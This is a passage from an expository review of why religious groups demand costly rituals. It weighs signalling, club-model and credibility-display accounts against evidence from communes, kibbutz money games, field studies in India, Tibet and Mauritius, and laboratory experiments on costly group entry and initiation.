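Suppose a group requires members to perform a rite. Membership is worth 6 to everyone, and believers also expect a divine reward worth 3 for performing the rite. If the rite costs 7, believers expect to gain 2 by joining and sceptics expect to lose 1. At any cost between 6 and 9, believers join and sceptics don't, whether or not the reward arrives. The range would be the same if belief instead reduced the felt cost of the rite by 3. Without either effect, no rite could separate the two groups.

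The gap also has to be larger than the gain from cheating. If a sceptic can make an extra 2 by joining and exploiting the members, only a sacrifice between 8 and 9 works. If cheating brings an extra 3 or more, no sacrifice of any size works.

A further assumption is that believers make better partners, which could be true if they believe in a god who punishes cheats. If they instead believed in a god who rewards barefoot processions but ignores fraud, people could still use the rite to distinguish believers from sceptics, but not to judge whom to trust.

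Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist who proposed the third account, objected that a ritual burdens an unbeliever about as much as a believer. An infected wound is just as dangerous to a devotee, and a devotee who sacrifices a goat loses just as much. This is a serious problem if the signal is thought to have evolved by natural selection, through its effects on survival and reproduction. It matters less if people learn which rituals to perform, because they respond to the burdens and rewards they perceive.

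But perceived costs are hard to measure. Researchers can't infer them from who takes part, because that would assume the conclusion they want to test. Biologists have attached long tail feathers to short-tailed birds to find out how a dishonest signal harms and benefits the bird. Researchers have no comparably simple way to make a sceptic signal like a devotee, let alone believe like one.

Signalling predicts that people who perform a costly rite were already more cooperative than those who refuse it. Screening in the club model implies the same, but substitution and Henrich's account do not. If a community abolished a rite that had worked only as a signal, members would be as willing to cooperate as before but would find it harder to know whom to trust. If the rite had worked by substitution, the same people would start contributing less to the group, because they would have more attractive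 alternatives outside it.

A cost may also separate people by taste rather than commitment. In one of Carvalho's models, a majority and a minority differ in tastes, in art or hobbies for example, that don't affect how much they contribute, and everyone prefers the company of people like themselves. The minority's group is smaller, so it suffers less from free riding and provides better benefits, and members of the majority want to join. An entry cost keeps them out because they value the minority's company less than the minority does. The rarer the minority's tastes, the higher the cost has to be. The members of a demanding group could therefore be unusually alike without being more honest than other people.

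### Displays that spread belief

In a signalling model, the share of believers is fixed and observers only learn who believes. Henrich's 2009 model explains how the share changes. People learn much of what they believe from others, but believing everything they hear would be risky. In one of his examples, a person who claims that blue mushrooms are safe to eat is more convincing if they eat one. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They would be odd or costly for someone who did not hold the belief, so they persuade others to adopt it.

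In his model, each person either holds a certain belief or doesn't, and either performs a costly practice or doesn't. Learners meet other people and tend to copy those who seem successful. They discount beliefs that people can express without sacrifice, but they do so less when a person's conduct matches the belief. This reduction is somewhat smaller for people who neither hold the belief nor perform the practice. People who already hold the belief also see the practice as more worthwhile.

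A simplified version shows why two very different societies can both be stable. Suppose learners give everyone a starting score of 10 for health and prosperity, and performing the practice visibly lowers a person's score by 2. Learners then add 3 if the person performs the practice and believes in it, or 1 if the person does neither.

| | Performs the practice | Doesn't perform it |
|---|---|---|
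| **Believes** | 11 | 10 |
| **Doesn't believe** | 8 | 11 |

Suppose also that people change either their belief or their practice, but not both at once. In a society where everyone believes and performs, someone who loses the belief but keeps performing drops from 11 to 8, and someone who keeps the belief but stops performing drops to 10. Others therefore have little reason to copy either person. In a society where nobody believes or performs, someone who adopts only the belief or only the practice also scores lower. Each society stays as it is unless enough people change together.

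The costly state lasts only if the practice costs less than the 3 points of credibility it earns. Otherwise believers do better by keeping the belief and dropping the practice. In Henrich's model, if believers expect the practice to bring them more in the afterlife than it costs, and consistent unbelievers get no extra credit, only the costly state is stable.

The case in the table involves no cooperation. A practice can persist because it is convincing, even if it benefits neither the people who perform it nor their neighbours. To explain cooperation, Henrich also has to assume that the belief encourages it, for instance by promising divine punishment for cheats, or that the practice itself benefits the group or strengthens its solidarity. Groups with such beliefs and practices might then do better than others and grow at their expense.

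The distinctive prediction is that costly acts change the people who watch them, including those who have nothing to gain from identifying a trustworthy partner. The generosity of onlookers at the Kavadi fits this account, but it also fits others. Better evidence would be a burdensome custom, perhaps concerning diet or sleep, that spread through a community without affecting how people treated one another, because signalling theory could not easily explain it.

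### A simulation of costly groups

Henrich's model has a single population that ends up either with the costly practice or without it. Real societies contain strict groups alongside many people who never join one. In 2011 the religion scholar Wesley Wildman and Sosis published a simulation of such a society. It had 300 simulated people and started with 20 groups that differed in how much they demanded.

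In each round, every simulated person met one other person. Meeting a group member whose conduct matched the group's beliefs made someone more inclined to join, and meeting a hypocrite made them less inclined. Members' inclination to leave changed in a similar way. People joined or left when the relevant inclination crossed a threshold. A group dissolved when it had fewer than four members and split when it had more than 30. Wildman and Sosis ran the simulation 100 times, for 5,000 rounds each time.

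The costly groups lasted, and in the version closest to Henrich's model they had an average of 227 members in total when joining was easy and leaving was hard, compared with 119 when joining was hard and leaving was easy. Occasional encounters with hostile outsiders added about 70 members, which is unsurprising because Wildman and Sosis assumed that such encounters make people want to join.

In all 100 runs, the leaders of groups that survived matched their conduct to their beliefs more consistently than the leaders of groups that died out, and the difference was statistically significant in 87% of runs. Surviving groups also demanded more in 94% of runs, and the difference was significant in 60%. Charisma mattered much less. The leaders of surviving groups had more of it in 65% of runs, but the difference was significant in only 8%.

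Wildman and Sosis explain the advantage of costly groups much as Henrich would, by arguing that costly displays overcome scepticism. Their formulas suggest another possible cause. With typical settings, meeting a member of a group with a cost of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes a person's inclinations only about a quarter as much as meeting a member of a group with a cost of 0.2. This weaker effect applies to bad impressions as well as good ones, so demanding groups may have survived partly because hypocrisy did them less damage.

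The simulation also has no shared benefits and no free riders. It shows that demanding groups could in principle keep members by persuasion alone, but not that those members would cooperate. Wildman and Sosis did not test the simulation against data from real groups.

### Newcomers, children and leaders

The accounts disagree most clearly about newcomers. If sacrifice is a signal, a community should ask the most of strangers, whose intentions it can't judge, and could ask less of people it has known for twenty years. In the club model, sacrifice also screens people as they join, but an extension by the economist Michael McBride implies that groups should ask less of newcomers at first. People learn to value a religion by taking part in it, so a group that demands full contributions immediately will turn away some who would have become devoted members. Carvalho uses this to explain why many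 religious groups tolerate some free riding by new members. In Henrich's account, existing members' sacrifices persuade newcomers, who can make their own sacrifices later.

Children raised in a community never apply to join it, so entry costs can't screen them. A rite that parents impose on a child signals the parents' commitment but reveals little about the child's until the child is old enough to realistically refuse. Signalling theory also doesn't explain why the child believes. In Henrich's model, children believe because they grow up among adults who make sacrifices for the belief, so parents who demand sacrifices but avoid making them should be less successful at passing it on.

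The club model can explain strict religious upbringing in another way if members produce belief together. In another of Carvalho's models, a member who spends a share *x* of their time in the group on prayer and study acquires the group's belief with probability *x*, and otherwise acquires the mainstream one. Each member then meets another at random and adopts that person's belief. If everyone spends 80% of the time on prayer and study, a member of a large group who spends none still has an 80% chance of becoming a believer. Since nobody gains by making the effort alone, the group has to require it. How much it can require depends on how strongly its members dislike the mainstream belief. Carvalho suggests that Episcopalian congregations may be unable to demand much because the surrounding society offers a close substitute.

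In Carvalho's model of veiling, a headscarf lets a Muslim woman study or work outside her community while committing her to its norms. The model predicts that a ban on veils leads some religious women to stay at home, which widens the difference between religious and non-religious lives. Parents then have more reason to invest in religious education, so a ban intended to make a community more secular can make it more religious.

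In club models, leaders mainly decide how much to ask of others. Carvalho and Sacks (2021) describe a choice between a large, inclusive club and a small, strict one that screens out less committed people. A larger club is valuable because members can share many of the benefits without using them up. In their model, strictness does not simply rise or fall as an economy develops. Carvalho also reports a strategy in which a leader starts with a few highly committed members and relies on them to pass on the belief. The group then becomes larger and stricter over time. This works only if there is no competing religious group and extremists have a disproportionate influence on the next generation.

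None of this requires leaders to make sacrifices themselves, but signalling theory gives them a reason to. People who ask for more trust have more to gain by faking commitment, so their followers should want stronger evidence. In Henrich's account, leaders' sacrifices matter because followers copy leaders more than they copy anyone else. A leader who keeps a vow of poverty makes the belief behind it more convincing, while publicly breaking the vow makes the belief less convincing. A leader's sincerity makes a belief more convincing whether the belief helps followers or harms them.

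## Evidence from religious communities

Researchers have tested these accounts by studying the records of old communes, having members of present-day communities play games for money, and asking villagers whom they turn to for help. People who take part in demanding rituals usually cooperate more, or at least have a better reputation for cooperating. The reason is harder to establish because most of the people in these studies chose their own rituals.

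### Communes that lasted

A commune fails if its members stop working for one another, so its lifespan is a rough measure of cooperation. Comparing 200 nineteenth-century American communes, Sosis found that religious communes were two to four times more likely than secular ones to survive in each year of their existence. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) then used historical data on the rituals and restrictions that 83 communes imposed on their members to test whether these demands helped explain survival. Communes that demanded more lasted longer, but only if they were religious, perhaps because nothing could disprove the beliefs behind their rules.

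The club model does not predict this split. In the congregation example, a ban on cards and dancing helps members whatever they believe about God, so a similar ban should also help a secular commune. Signalling theory fits the split better, at least in the version where believers expect a divine reward for their sacrifice and sceptics don't.

Longer survival could also have led to more recorded rules, which would explain some of the correlation between strictness and lifespan. A commune that survived for 60 years had more time to adopt rules and leave records of them than one that collapsed after two.

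Earlier conclusions about religion and commune survival typically rested on comparing those two things alone. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, by Bader, Mencken and Parker, analysed 454 modern American communes and took other characteristics into account. It found that religion had no significant direct effect on whether a commune survived, while the commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did.

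This result doesn't refute Sosis and Bressler, who asked how much a commune demanded of its members, not just whether it was religious. Holding population and age constant may also hide some of religion's benefit, since religious communes will be larger and older if shared worship keeps members from leaving. But it is equally possible that religious communes lasted because they tended to own land.

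### A money game on the kibbutz

Israeli kibbutzim allow a closer look because researchers can measure individual members' behavior. On a traditional kibbutz, a dishwasher and a surgeon receive the same income, and the community pays for everyone's food, housing and electricity, so anyone can free ride by working little or consuming a lot. Most kibbutzim are firmly secular, but 16 belong to a federation of Modern Orthodox Jews, who follow traditional religious law while taking part in modern life.

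*Religious Ritual and Cooperation* (Sosis and Ruffle, 2003) and *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) compare religious and secular kibbutzim. The second paper covers 558 members of 18 kibbutzim, seven of them religious. Ruffle and Sosis matched each religious kibbutz with secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of communal ownership.

Two members of the same kibbutz, who did not know each other's identity, shared an envelope containing 100 shekels, then worth about $25. Each sat at home with an experimenter and decided how much to take. If together they took more than 100 shekels, neither got anything. Otherwise, each kept what they had taken, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and divided it equally between the two.

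If both players take 30 shekels, the 40 left over are increased to 60 and split equally, so each player ends up with 60. A player who expects the other to take 30 can do better by taking 70, which leaves the other with only 30. As long as the claims don't total more than 100, each shekel a player leaves in the envelope costs that player a quarter of a shekel and gives the partner three quarters, so the amount taken is a measure of selfishness.

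| Group | Players | Average taken (shekels) | Average they expected their partner to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious men who attend synagogue daily | 68 | 27.2 | 36.1 |
| Religious men who attend less often | 34 | 33.1 | 42.6 |
| Religious women | 108 | 33.7 | 41.0 |
| Secular men | 170 | 30.1 | 39.2 |
| Secular women | 172 | 30.5 | 43.0 |

The men who prayed at the synagogue every day took the least and expected the least greed from others. Religious members as a whole were no more cooperative than secular ones, taking an average of 31.8 shekels compared with 30.3. The matching may have made this a hard comparison for the religious members, since it selected some of the most successful and most communal secular kibbutzim.

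Ruffle and Sosis also report that daily attenders took about 10 shekels less than secular members, although the averages in the table differ by only about 3. The larger figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, and it applies to someone who has spent none of their life on the kibbutz. In the same model, religious members take about 1 shekel more for every tenth of their life spent there, while the amount secular members take hardly changes. The average daily attender had spent two thirds of his life on his kibbutz, which reduces the 10-shekel gap by more than 6 shekels.

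Religious men and women both keep the dietary laws, dress modestly and rest on the Sabbath. But Jewish law obliges men to pray in public three times a day, in a group of at least ten, while women's main rituals take place in private or at home. Religious men took 29.9 shekels on average and religious women 33.7, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Self-selection is an unlikely explanation, because people do not choose their sex in order to pray more. A general difference between the sexes is also unlikely to explain the result, because secular men and women behaved almost identically.

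Signalling alone would not produce this gap, because a signal shows which men are cooperative without making men as a group more cooperative than women. Public prayer may make the men who perform it more cooperative, or its burden may drive less cooperative men away from religious kibbutzim while less cooperative women stay. The club model allows for the second explanation because it treats sacrifice as a way to screen members.

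Secular members also made sacrifices. Those who worked outside the kibbutz took about 6 shekels less than other secular members. Many were professionals who handed over high salaries and received the same income as everyone else, so they gave up more by staying than a kibbutz gardener did. Secular members also took about a quarter of a shekel less for each weekly meal they ate in the communal dining hall. Neither outside work nor communal meals predicted cooperation on the religious kibbutzim, where both were about as common.

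A ritual's meaning may depend on its community in the same way. Ruffle and Sosis cite a 1992 experiment in which university students in two American towns played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups. In Logan, Utah, which is largely Mormon, Mormon students who attended church more often also cooperated more. Church attendance made no difference among the other students in Logan, or among students in Eugene-Springfield, Oregon, where far fewer people go to church.

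Kibbutz members also did not extend this cooperation to outsiders. In an earlier study with the same game, kibbutz members who played against city residents took 35.2 shekels on average, about the same as city residents took from one another.

### Reputation and help

The envelope game can't show whether people treat daily worshippers better, because the players didn't know who they were playing with. Studies of reputation and mutual help address that question more directly.

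In 2012 the anthropologist Montserrat Soler published a study of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion. Members reported how much help they gave and received, and played a public goods game, in which each person decides how much money to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. More committed members were more generous in the game. Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, describe the link between religious commitment and help received as only marginally significant.

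Soler excluded religious acts that are themselves cooperative from her measure of commitment. Someone who cooks for a temple feast is already helping others, so counting the cooking as a ritual would guarantee a correlation between ritual and helpfulness. She also expected people who needed more help to signal more, but her results on this were mixed. If need does drive participation, a member who looks committed may have a lot to gain from the group and little to offer it.

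The anthropologist Eleanor Power studied two villages in South India and published her results in 2017. Villagers who performed costly religious acts had better reputations among their neighbours for several good qualities, and different acts were associated with different qualities. People were also more willing to form supportive relationships with those who worshipped regularly or took part in costlier public rituals.

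Power also found that villagers were less likely to build a relationship with someone who performed a grand display before the large crowd at the annual festival (cited in Ge, DongZhi and Mace, 2024, *Religiosity and gender bias structure social networks*). Ge and colleagues suggest that observers discount a sacrifice when they think the performer wants money or status. Simple signalling models do not account for this, because in them a larger sacrifice is always at least as convincing as a smaller one.

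Ge and colleagues studied 289 adults in a Tibetan farming village. Some villagers go on pilgrimages that last from a month to over a year, prostrating themselves every few steps along the way. Others pray and prostrate themselves daily at home. The researchers asked each person to name up to five people they would turn to for various kinds of help, such as farm work, a loan or advice.

Villagers who were more religious received more nominations. Regular daily practice brought men and women similar increases. Distant pilgrimages benefited men slightly more, even though women invested about as much in them. The trust a pilgrimage earns therefore seems to depend on who makes it as well as on the size of the sacrifice.

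A nomination is an odd reward, since it means that neighbours ask the devout person for help. Ge and colleagues argue that helpers may later gain prestige or receive help in return. They don't claim that devotion caused the nominations. People with many friends may find it easier to join a pilgrimage, and respected people may feel more pressure to appear devout.

Villagers also share harvests, lend money and look after each other's children for decades, so a person can earn a reputation for honesty through these dealings. The same history could make neighbours notice and praise a person's piety. To isolate the effect of a ritual, researchers would have to find people who knew about someone's devotion but nothing else about them, and a village has few such people.

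### Pain and expected rewards at the Kavadi

Donations are a more direct measure than reputation. The performers and onlookers in the 2013 Kavadi study donated to the temple that organised the ritual, according to Kundtová Klocová and colleagues. A gift to the temple could show loyalty to an institution or gratitude to a god, so it doesn't necessarily mean the donor would treat a neighbour fairly.

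People who perceived the rite as more painful gave more, whether they had performed it or watched it. Brusse and colleagues point out that this seems at first to conflict with signalling theory. If commitment makes a ritual easier to bear, the most committed people should report less pain and give more. However, the theory's central prediction is about the people who stayed away, who should expect to suffer more or gain less if they took part. The 2013 study has no data on them.

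Kundtová Klocová and colleagues partly filled this gap. They recruited 369 people in Mauritius, some of them Tamil Hindus and the rest Christians, who rarely take part in the Kavadi. Each person saw a randomly assigned photograph of either a Kavadi participant or a hiker with a heavy backpack, and imagined doing what it showed. The hike served as a control in case the Hindus and Christians had different attitudes to physical effort.

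Sosis suggested that people who grow up with a ritual see it as less costly. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues proposed instead that believers may see it as more costly but take part because they expect supernatural rewards that outsiders don't.

| Judgement about the Kavadi | Tamils | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Would cost more than 4,000 rupees | 76% | 54% |
| Would hurt little or not at all | 77% | 41% |
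| Most common answer on whether it would help with money problems | Certainly | Quite likely |

Tamils expected the ritual to cost more money but involve less pain and effort than the other group did, while both groups gave similar estimates of the preparation time. Tamils also listed more benefits, most prominently closeness to God and purification, and thought the ritual more likely to cure illness and drive away evil spirits. The groups' views of the hike did not differ in this way.

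The evidence on benefits supports the version of signalling theory in which everyone may face a similar cost but believers expect more in return. The evidence on cost is less clear. Kavadi participants are not supposed to show pain, because showing it suggests insincerity, so Tamils may have been repeating a norm instead of predicting what they would feel. Studies elsewhere also disagree. Fire-walkers in Greece often call their ritual easy, while Christians in Spain and the United States judged religious sacrifices more costly than secular people did.

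One prediction failed. If people make greater sacrifices to obtain greater rewards, believers should expect a more intense Kavadi to bring more benefits. The most common answer in both groups was that greater intensity would make no difference. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues suggest that the photographs may already have shown as much hardship as most participants considered appropriate, especially since the study recruited from the middle and upper classes, whose members often frown on extreme displays.

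The choice of outsiders is a bigger limitation. A Tamil community has most reason to fear free riding by other Tamils who know the customs, can join the procession without attracting attention and don't care much about the group. A Christian who joined might look suspicious, a further deterrent that the study didn't measure. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues suggest comparing people of the same cultural background who do and don't take part.

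### Which assumptions researchers have tested

Brusse and colleagues divide the signalling explanation into three predictions: observers respond to the signal, people who send it are better partners, and the signal is reliable because it burdens better partners less, or benefits them more, than it would others. They then checked what a sample of field studies and surveys had measured. The table applies the three predictions to the four studies of living communities that predate that audit.

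| Study | Did others respond? | Did performers cooperate more? | Did costs or benefits differ with commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kibbutzim | Not measured | Yes, in a game | Assumed |
| Candomblé | Weak evidence of more help | Yes, in a game | Not tested |
| South India | Yes, better reputations | Known only from neighbours' opinions | Not tested |
| Kavadi, 2013 | Not measured | Yes, in donations | Pain measured, but not for people who stayed away |

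The audit counts the kibbutz research as evidence for the first prediction as well as the second. This seems too generous, because the players knew only that their partner belonged to the same kibbutz, so they couldn't respond to the partner's synagogue attendance.

The first prediction has more supporting evidence than the others. In one experiment, people trusted those who gave to religious charities or kept religious dietary rules, even across religious divides. But this trust doesn't prove that the signals are reliable. People may trust the devout because they have learned that devout people are honest, or because their religion teaches them to.

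The third prediction had no direct support in 2022. Brusse and colleagues knew of no data on how people thought the cost of a ritual varied with the performer's commitment, and they thought such data would be a good start. The later Mauritius study provides something similar, but its main tests compare Tamils with Christians, rather than more committed Tamils with less committed ones.

Some field evidence supports Henrich's account, in which sacrifices spread belief. In surveys, parents' religious conduct predicted their children's beliefs better than the parents' professed beliefs did. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, people who had seen more costly religious behaviour in earlier generations were more likely to be religious. Some of this evidence relies on grown children's memories of their parents' sacrifices, which believers may be more likely to remember. The evidence also doesn't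 show whether the children became more cooperative.

Few studies collected data that could distinguish between the accounts. The Kavadi researchers measured giving but not whether onlookers' beliefs changed, and the surveys of parents and children measured belief but not cooperation. Brusse and colleagues consider the accounts compatible. Sacrifice could spread a belief and also help people find others who share it.

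### Selection, shared causes and change

Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge that men who attend synagogue daily may already be the kind who would leave money in an envelope. In the 2007 abstract of *Does It Pay To Pray?*, they wrote that ritual and cooperation go together "either through selection or a causal relationship".

Selection could explain the whole difference among the religious men. Suppose that 58 of the 102 men are conscientious by temperament and take 24 shekels each, while the other 44 take 36. Suppose also that prayer has no effect on how much anyone takes, but 50 of the conscientious men attend daily, compared with 18 of the others. Daily attenders would then take 27.2 shekels on average and the rest 33.2, almost exactly what Ruffle and Sosis found.

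Selection of this kind counts against the claim that prayer made a man cooperative, but it is compatible with the claim that attendance reveals something about him, since in signalling theory ritual sorts people who already differ. It also leaves open whether attendance stays informative because prayer takes effort. A kibbutz member receives his income however often he prays, so an uncooperative man may have little reason to fake devotion. Daily attendance could therefore be a good guide to character only because nobody has tried to exploit it, and it might stop being one if the kibbutz began to reward it.

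Members of these communities are also self-selected. Ruffle and Sosis (2002), in *Just How Cooperative are Kibbutz Members?*, note that kibbutz members have voluntarily chosen a life of cooperation and equality. Those who found it intolerable could leave, which removed them from the pool of people who played the game. A ritual that increases cooperation among people who have chosen communal life may have less effect in a population that hasn't.

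Other shared causes are harder to see. At the Kavadi, people of lower social standing tend to endure more physical hardship, while wealthier participants spend money on offerings. People who perform the ritual more intensely are also more likely to report a chronic illness, and many take part hoping for a cure. The number of piercings may therefore reflect a person's health and income as much as their commitment.

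Sample size is also a problem, especially for claims about whole communities. The kibbutz study has 558 players but only seven religious kibbutzim, and members of each kibbutz share leaders, finances and local customs. Power's work covers two villages, and Ge and colleagues' covers one. Interviewing more people in the same village makes the estimate for that village more precise but doesn't show whether other villages are similar.

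Finally, a ritual may change people over time. On the religious kibbutzim, women who had spent their whole lives there took about 11 shekels more than new arrivals. Among men, the difference was about 9 shekels for those who attended synagogue less than daily and about 4 shekels, too small to distinguish from zero, for those who attended daily. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that communal life wears down initial idealism and that regular prayer counteracts this.

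The same pattern would appear if prayer preserved nobody's enthusiasm but men whose idealism had faded stopped going every day, leaving only the cooperative ones among the daily attenders. Each man played once and reported his attendance at the time, so the data can't show whether attendance or cooperation changed first. Researchers who followed English women over time found that churchgoing increased the help they received from fellow believers, but didn't measure how much help the women gave.

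## Controlled experiments with people

The kibbutz men who prayed every day chose to do so, which makes it hard to tell whether prayer made them generous. In an experiment, researchers can decide who faces a cost. If they let people choose whether to pay, they can test whether those who pay are more cooperative. If they instead make randomly chosen people pay, the payment is not evidence of how cooperative those people already were, so any extra cooperation must come from paying. Researchers can also show strangers that someone has paid and measure whether they trust that person more. To learn whether the option to pay benefits a group overall, they also need a comparison group without that option.

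### Paying to join a group

Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, had Czech university students play a public goods game in groups of four. In each of five rounds, every player received 40 crowns (about £1.30) and decided how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so each crown contributed returned half a crown to each of the four players, including the contributor. If everyone contributed everything, each player would end the round with 80 crowns, but a player who kept everything while the others contributed everything would end with 100.

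About a week earlier, the students had chosen between two kinds of group. Members of both were instructed to contribute as much as possible. In one kind, members also gave up some of their money before every round, to nobody's benefit, to show that they intended to contribute. The price was randomly set at 6 crowns for some students and 1 crown for others. Contributions were anonymous, but everyone in a paying group knew that the other three members had also paid.

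Before they chose, the students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, and these answers could affect their earnings. Of the 372 students, 171 roughly matched what others gave and 94 gave little or nothing. The other 107 matched small contributions but took advantage of large ones.

| Type of student | Chose to pay 6 crowns | Chose to pay 1 crown |
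|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 57% | 67% |
| Cooperative until tempted | 46% | 70% |
| Selfish | 32% | 61% |

The higher price put off selfish students more than cooperative ones, but it is uncertain whether it separated the two groups better than the lower price did. Neither price came close to separating them completely. If the mix of students was the same at both prices, selfish students made up about 17% of those who paid 6 crowns and 23% of those who paid 1, compared with 25% of all students. The higher price also kept out 43% of the cooperative students.

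Under simple signalling models, a 6-crown payment should not keep free riders out. A student who paid it and then contributed nothing, while three others contributed all they had left, would have ended the round with 85 crowns. Contributing nothing in a group with no fee, where the other members contributed half their money, would have left the same student with 70. Perhaps selfish students stayed away because they judged the payment differently. At the higher price, 30% of them called it a waste when explaining their choice, compared with 14% of cooperative students. This fits Sosis's idea that uncommitted people perceive a higher cost, but some of the selfish students may have doubted that the others would contribute.

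In the end, 284 students played. The earnings in the table are what the researchers' statistical model implies for all five rounds.

| Group | Chance of contributing nothing | Chance of contributing everything | Earnings (crowns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid 6 crowns | 6% | 34% | 286 |
| Refused to pay 6 crowns | 25% | 13% | 287 |
| Paid 1 crown | 8% | 26% | 313 |
| Refused to pay 1 crown | 16% | 8% | 284 |

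Students who paid 6 crowns cooperated more but earned no more, because each of them paid 30 crowns over the game, which left less money to double. Those who paid 1 crown earned the most, even though this price had barely sorted the students by type. Paying may have reassured them about one another, or it may have separated them by some trait that the earlier questions missed.

Lang and colleagues' experiment compares students who signalled with students who refused. It doesn't show how students would have behaved without any signal, because everybody had the option to pay. The free groups can't stand in for a population without the signal, since they had lost many of the most cooperative players.

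### Choosing to pay and having to pay

*The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) reports four similar online experiments with Americans. Participants played one round with $2 each, and joining a paying group cost either 30 cents or 5 cents. In three experiments, the team with the larger pool also took a quarter of a rival team's pool. In the last experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to paying and free groups.

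| Experiment | How people came to pay | Contribution by payers | Contribution by non-payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival team | By choice | 60% | 47% |
| Rival team | By choice | 68% | 50% |
| Rival team, price taken from a separate bonus | By choice | 67% | 47% |
| Rival team | By random assignment | 58% | 55% |

When people could choose whether to pay, those who paid contributed 13 to 20 percentage points more of their remaining money than those who didn't. When the researchers imposed the payment, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In simulated contests, teams that had to pay also earned less than teams that didn't. This is strong evidence that giving up a small sum mostly reveals who is cooperative and does little to make people cooperative.

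Participants in the third experiment underestimated how informative the payment was. They expected payers to contribute only about 3 percentage points more than non-payers, but the actual gap was 20. If three partners each contribute 3 percentage points more of their $2, the pool grows by 18 cents, and each player's share of the doubled sum is 9 cents. Leaving aside the contest with the rival team, that justifies a price of 5 cents but not one of 30. The actual gap was worth 60 cents. Many cooperative people may have refused to pay the higher price because they underestimated the benefit.

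The lower price also separated cooperative people from the others better in two of these experiments, the opposite of the Czech pattern. Without a rival team, 45% of cooperative people and 20% of the others paid when the price was 5 cents, compared with 38% and 33% when it was 30 cents. Lang and colleagues suggest that the higher price attracted some selfish people who hoped to find generous victims. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* (Lang, Ružičková and colleagues, 2026), a later set of studies with 2,223 people, may help explain the mixed results. When participants had time to think, cooperative people chose the low-cost signal more often than selfish people did, and contributed more. Under time pressure, only the high-cost signal separated the two types, and choosing it did not reliably predict cooperation.

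In the second experiment, 44% of payers were willing to give up a dollar to remove two dollars from the rival team's pool, compared with 31% of non-payers. The third experiment found a similar gap, but people whom the researchers had assigned to pay were no more willing to do this than the rest. The signal therefore attracted people who would make sacrifices for their own side, including sacrifices that harmed others.

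According to the club model, a sacrifice can also increase cooperation without revealing anything, if it makes withholding contributions less attractive. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Endogenous group formation via unproductive costs* by letting people join groups whose members earned a lower return on money they kept for themselves. Free riders tended to avoid these groups. Members contributed more, partly because keeping money brought them less, and they were better off despite the sacrifice.

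After a player burns 30 cents, a cent kept is still worth a cent and a cent contributed still returns half a cent, so contributing a cent still costs the player half a cent. If a group instead reduced the value of each cent kept to 0.7 cents, contributing it would cost only 0.2 cents. In the random assignment experiment, a sunk cost had little effect on the people who paid it, but an imposed rule that changed the value of keeping money could still make them contribute more.

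### Whether hardship makes people value a group

The main alternative to the signalling explanation is effort justification, the idea that people value something more if they suffered to get it. The usual explanation for this is cognitive dissonance. People find it uncomfortable to believe both that they went through an ordeal to join a group and that the group is worthless, and the easiest way to relieve the discomfort may be to think better of the group.

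*The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) tested this with 63 college women who had volunteered to discuss the psychology of sex. A third of them, chosen at random, had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the male experimenter before they could join. Another third read five milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened to a recording that they believed was a live discussion by their new group. It was about the sexual behaviour of lower animals, and the researchers had made it as dull and incoherent as they could.

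The women rated the discussion and its participants on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Those who went through the severe initiation gave an average total of 195, compared with 171 after the mild one and 167 after none. The women were randomly assigned to these conditions, so enthusiasm for joining cannot easily explain the difference. Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, modified the experiment to rule out other explanations, and later studies also found the effect with electric shocks and discomfort. When Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original with 70 people, the effect of severity depended on whether they received a reward for completing the task. Dissonance theory gives a reason to expect this, because people can also use a reward to justify the unpleasantness.

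These results are consistent with the finding that a forced payment hardly changed anyone. The mild initiation made no significant difference in 1959 either, and Aronson and Mills concluded that an initiation has to be severe enough to count as a real investment. Losing 30 cents from money that an experimenter has just provided is surely mild. However, the women in the 1959 experiment only rated how much they liked a group. They couldn't help or exploit its members, so the experiment doesn't show that valuing a group more leads people to cooperate.

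Evidence from real initiations is less favourable. Lang and colleagues cite a study of university fraternities that found no reliable link between the severity of hazing and later commitment to the group. They also cite Lodewijkx and Syroit's research on Dutch student organisations with initiations lasting three to four weeks. Such initiations involve far more hardship than reading aloud, but they also give newcomers time to form a realistic opinion of the group.

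Aronson and Mills deliberately excluded the shared ordeal that most rituals include. They told the women that the existing members had joined before the test was introduced, so that nobody would feel close to the group for having gone through the same thing. Their result therefore concerns embarrassment experienced alone, and a procession that hundreds of people endure together might affect them differently.

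### What observers infer from sacrifice

Experiments also support the claim that observers trust people who make religious sacrifices, but less consistently when the two belong to different religions. In *Costly Signaling Increases Trust, Even Across Religious Affiliations*, Hall, Cohen and colleagues (2015) asked Christians to judge Christians and Muslims. In two experiments, some of the people being judged gave to religious charities, and in a third, some kept religious dietary rules. Participants reported more trust in those who did, whether they were Christian or Muslim. A fourth experiment also linked costly signalling with trust in both groups.

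In Mauritius, by contrast, *The Boundaries of Trust* (2018) found that visible markers of religion led people to invest more money only in members of their own group. Participants rated a person as less trustworthy if the face suggested their own ancestry but bore a marker of another religion. Hellyer and colleagues (2026) found that headscarves and beards often reduced perceived trustworthiness, even among highly religious people. They conclude that such markers suggest more about a person than religiousness. The results may also differ because a headscarf is a different signal from a donation. Still, the same conduct can mean different things to different observers, and a stranger who has to rely on it may misread it.

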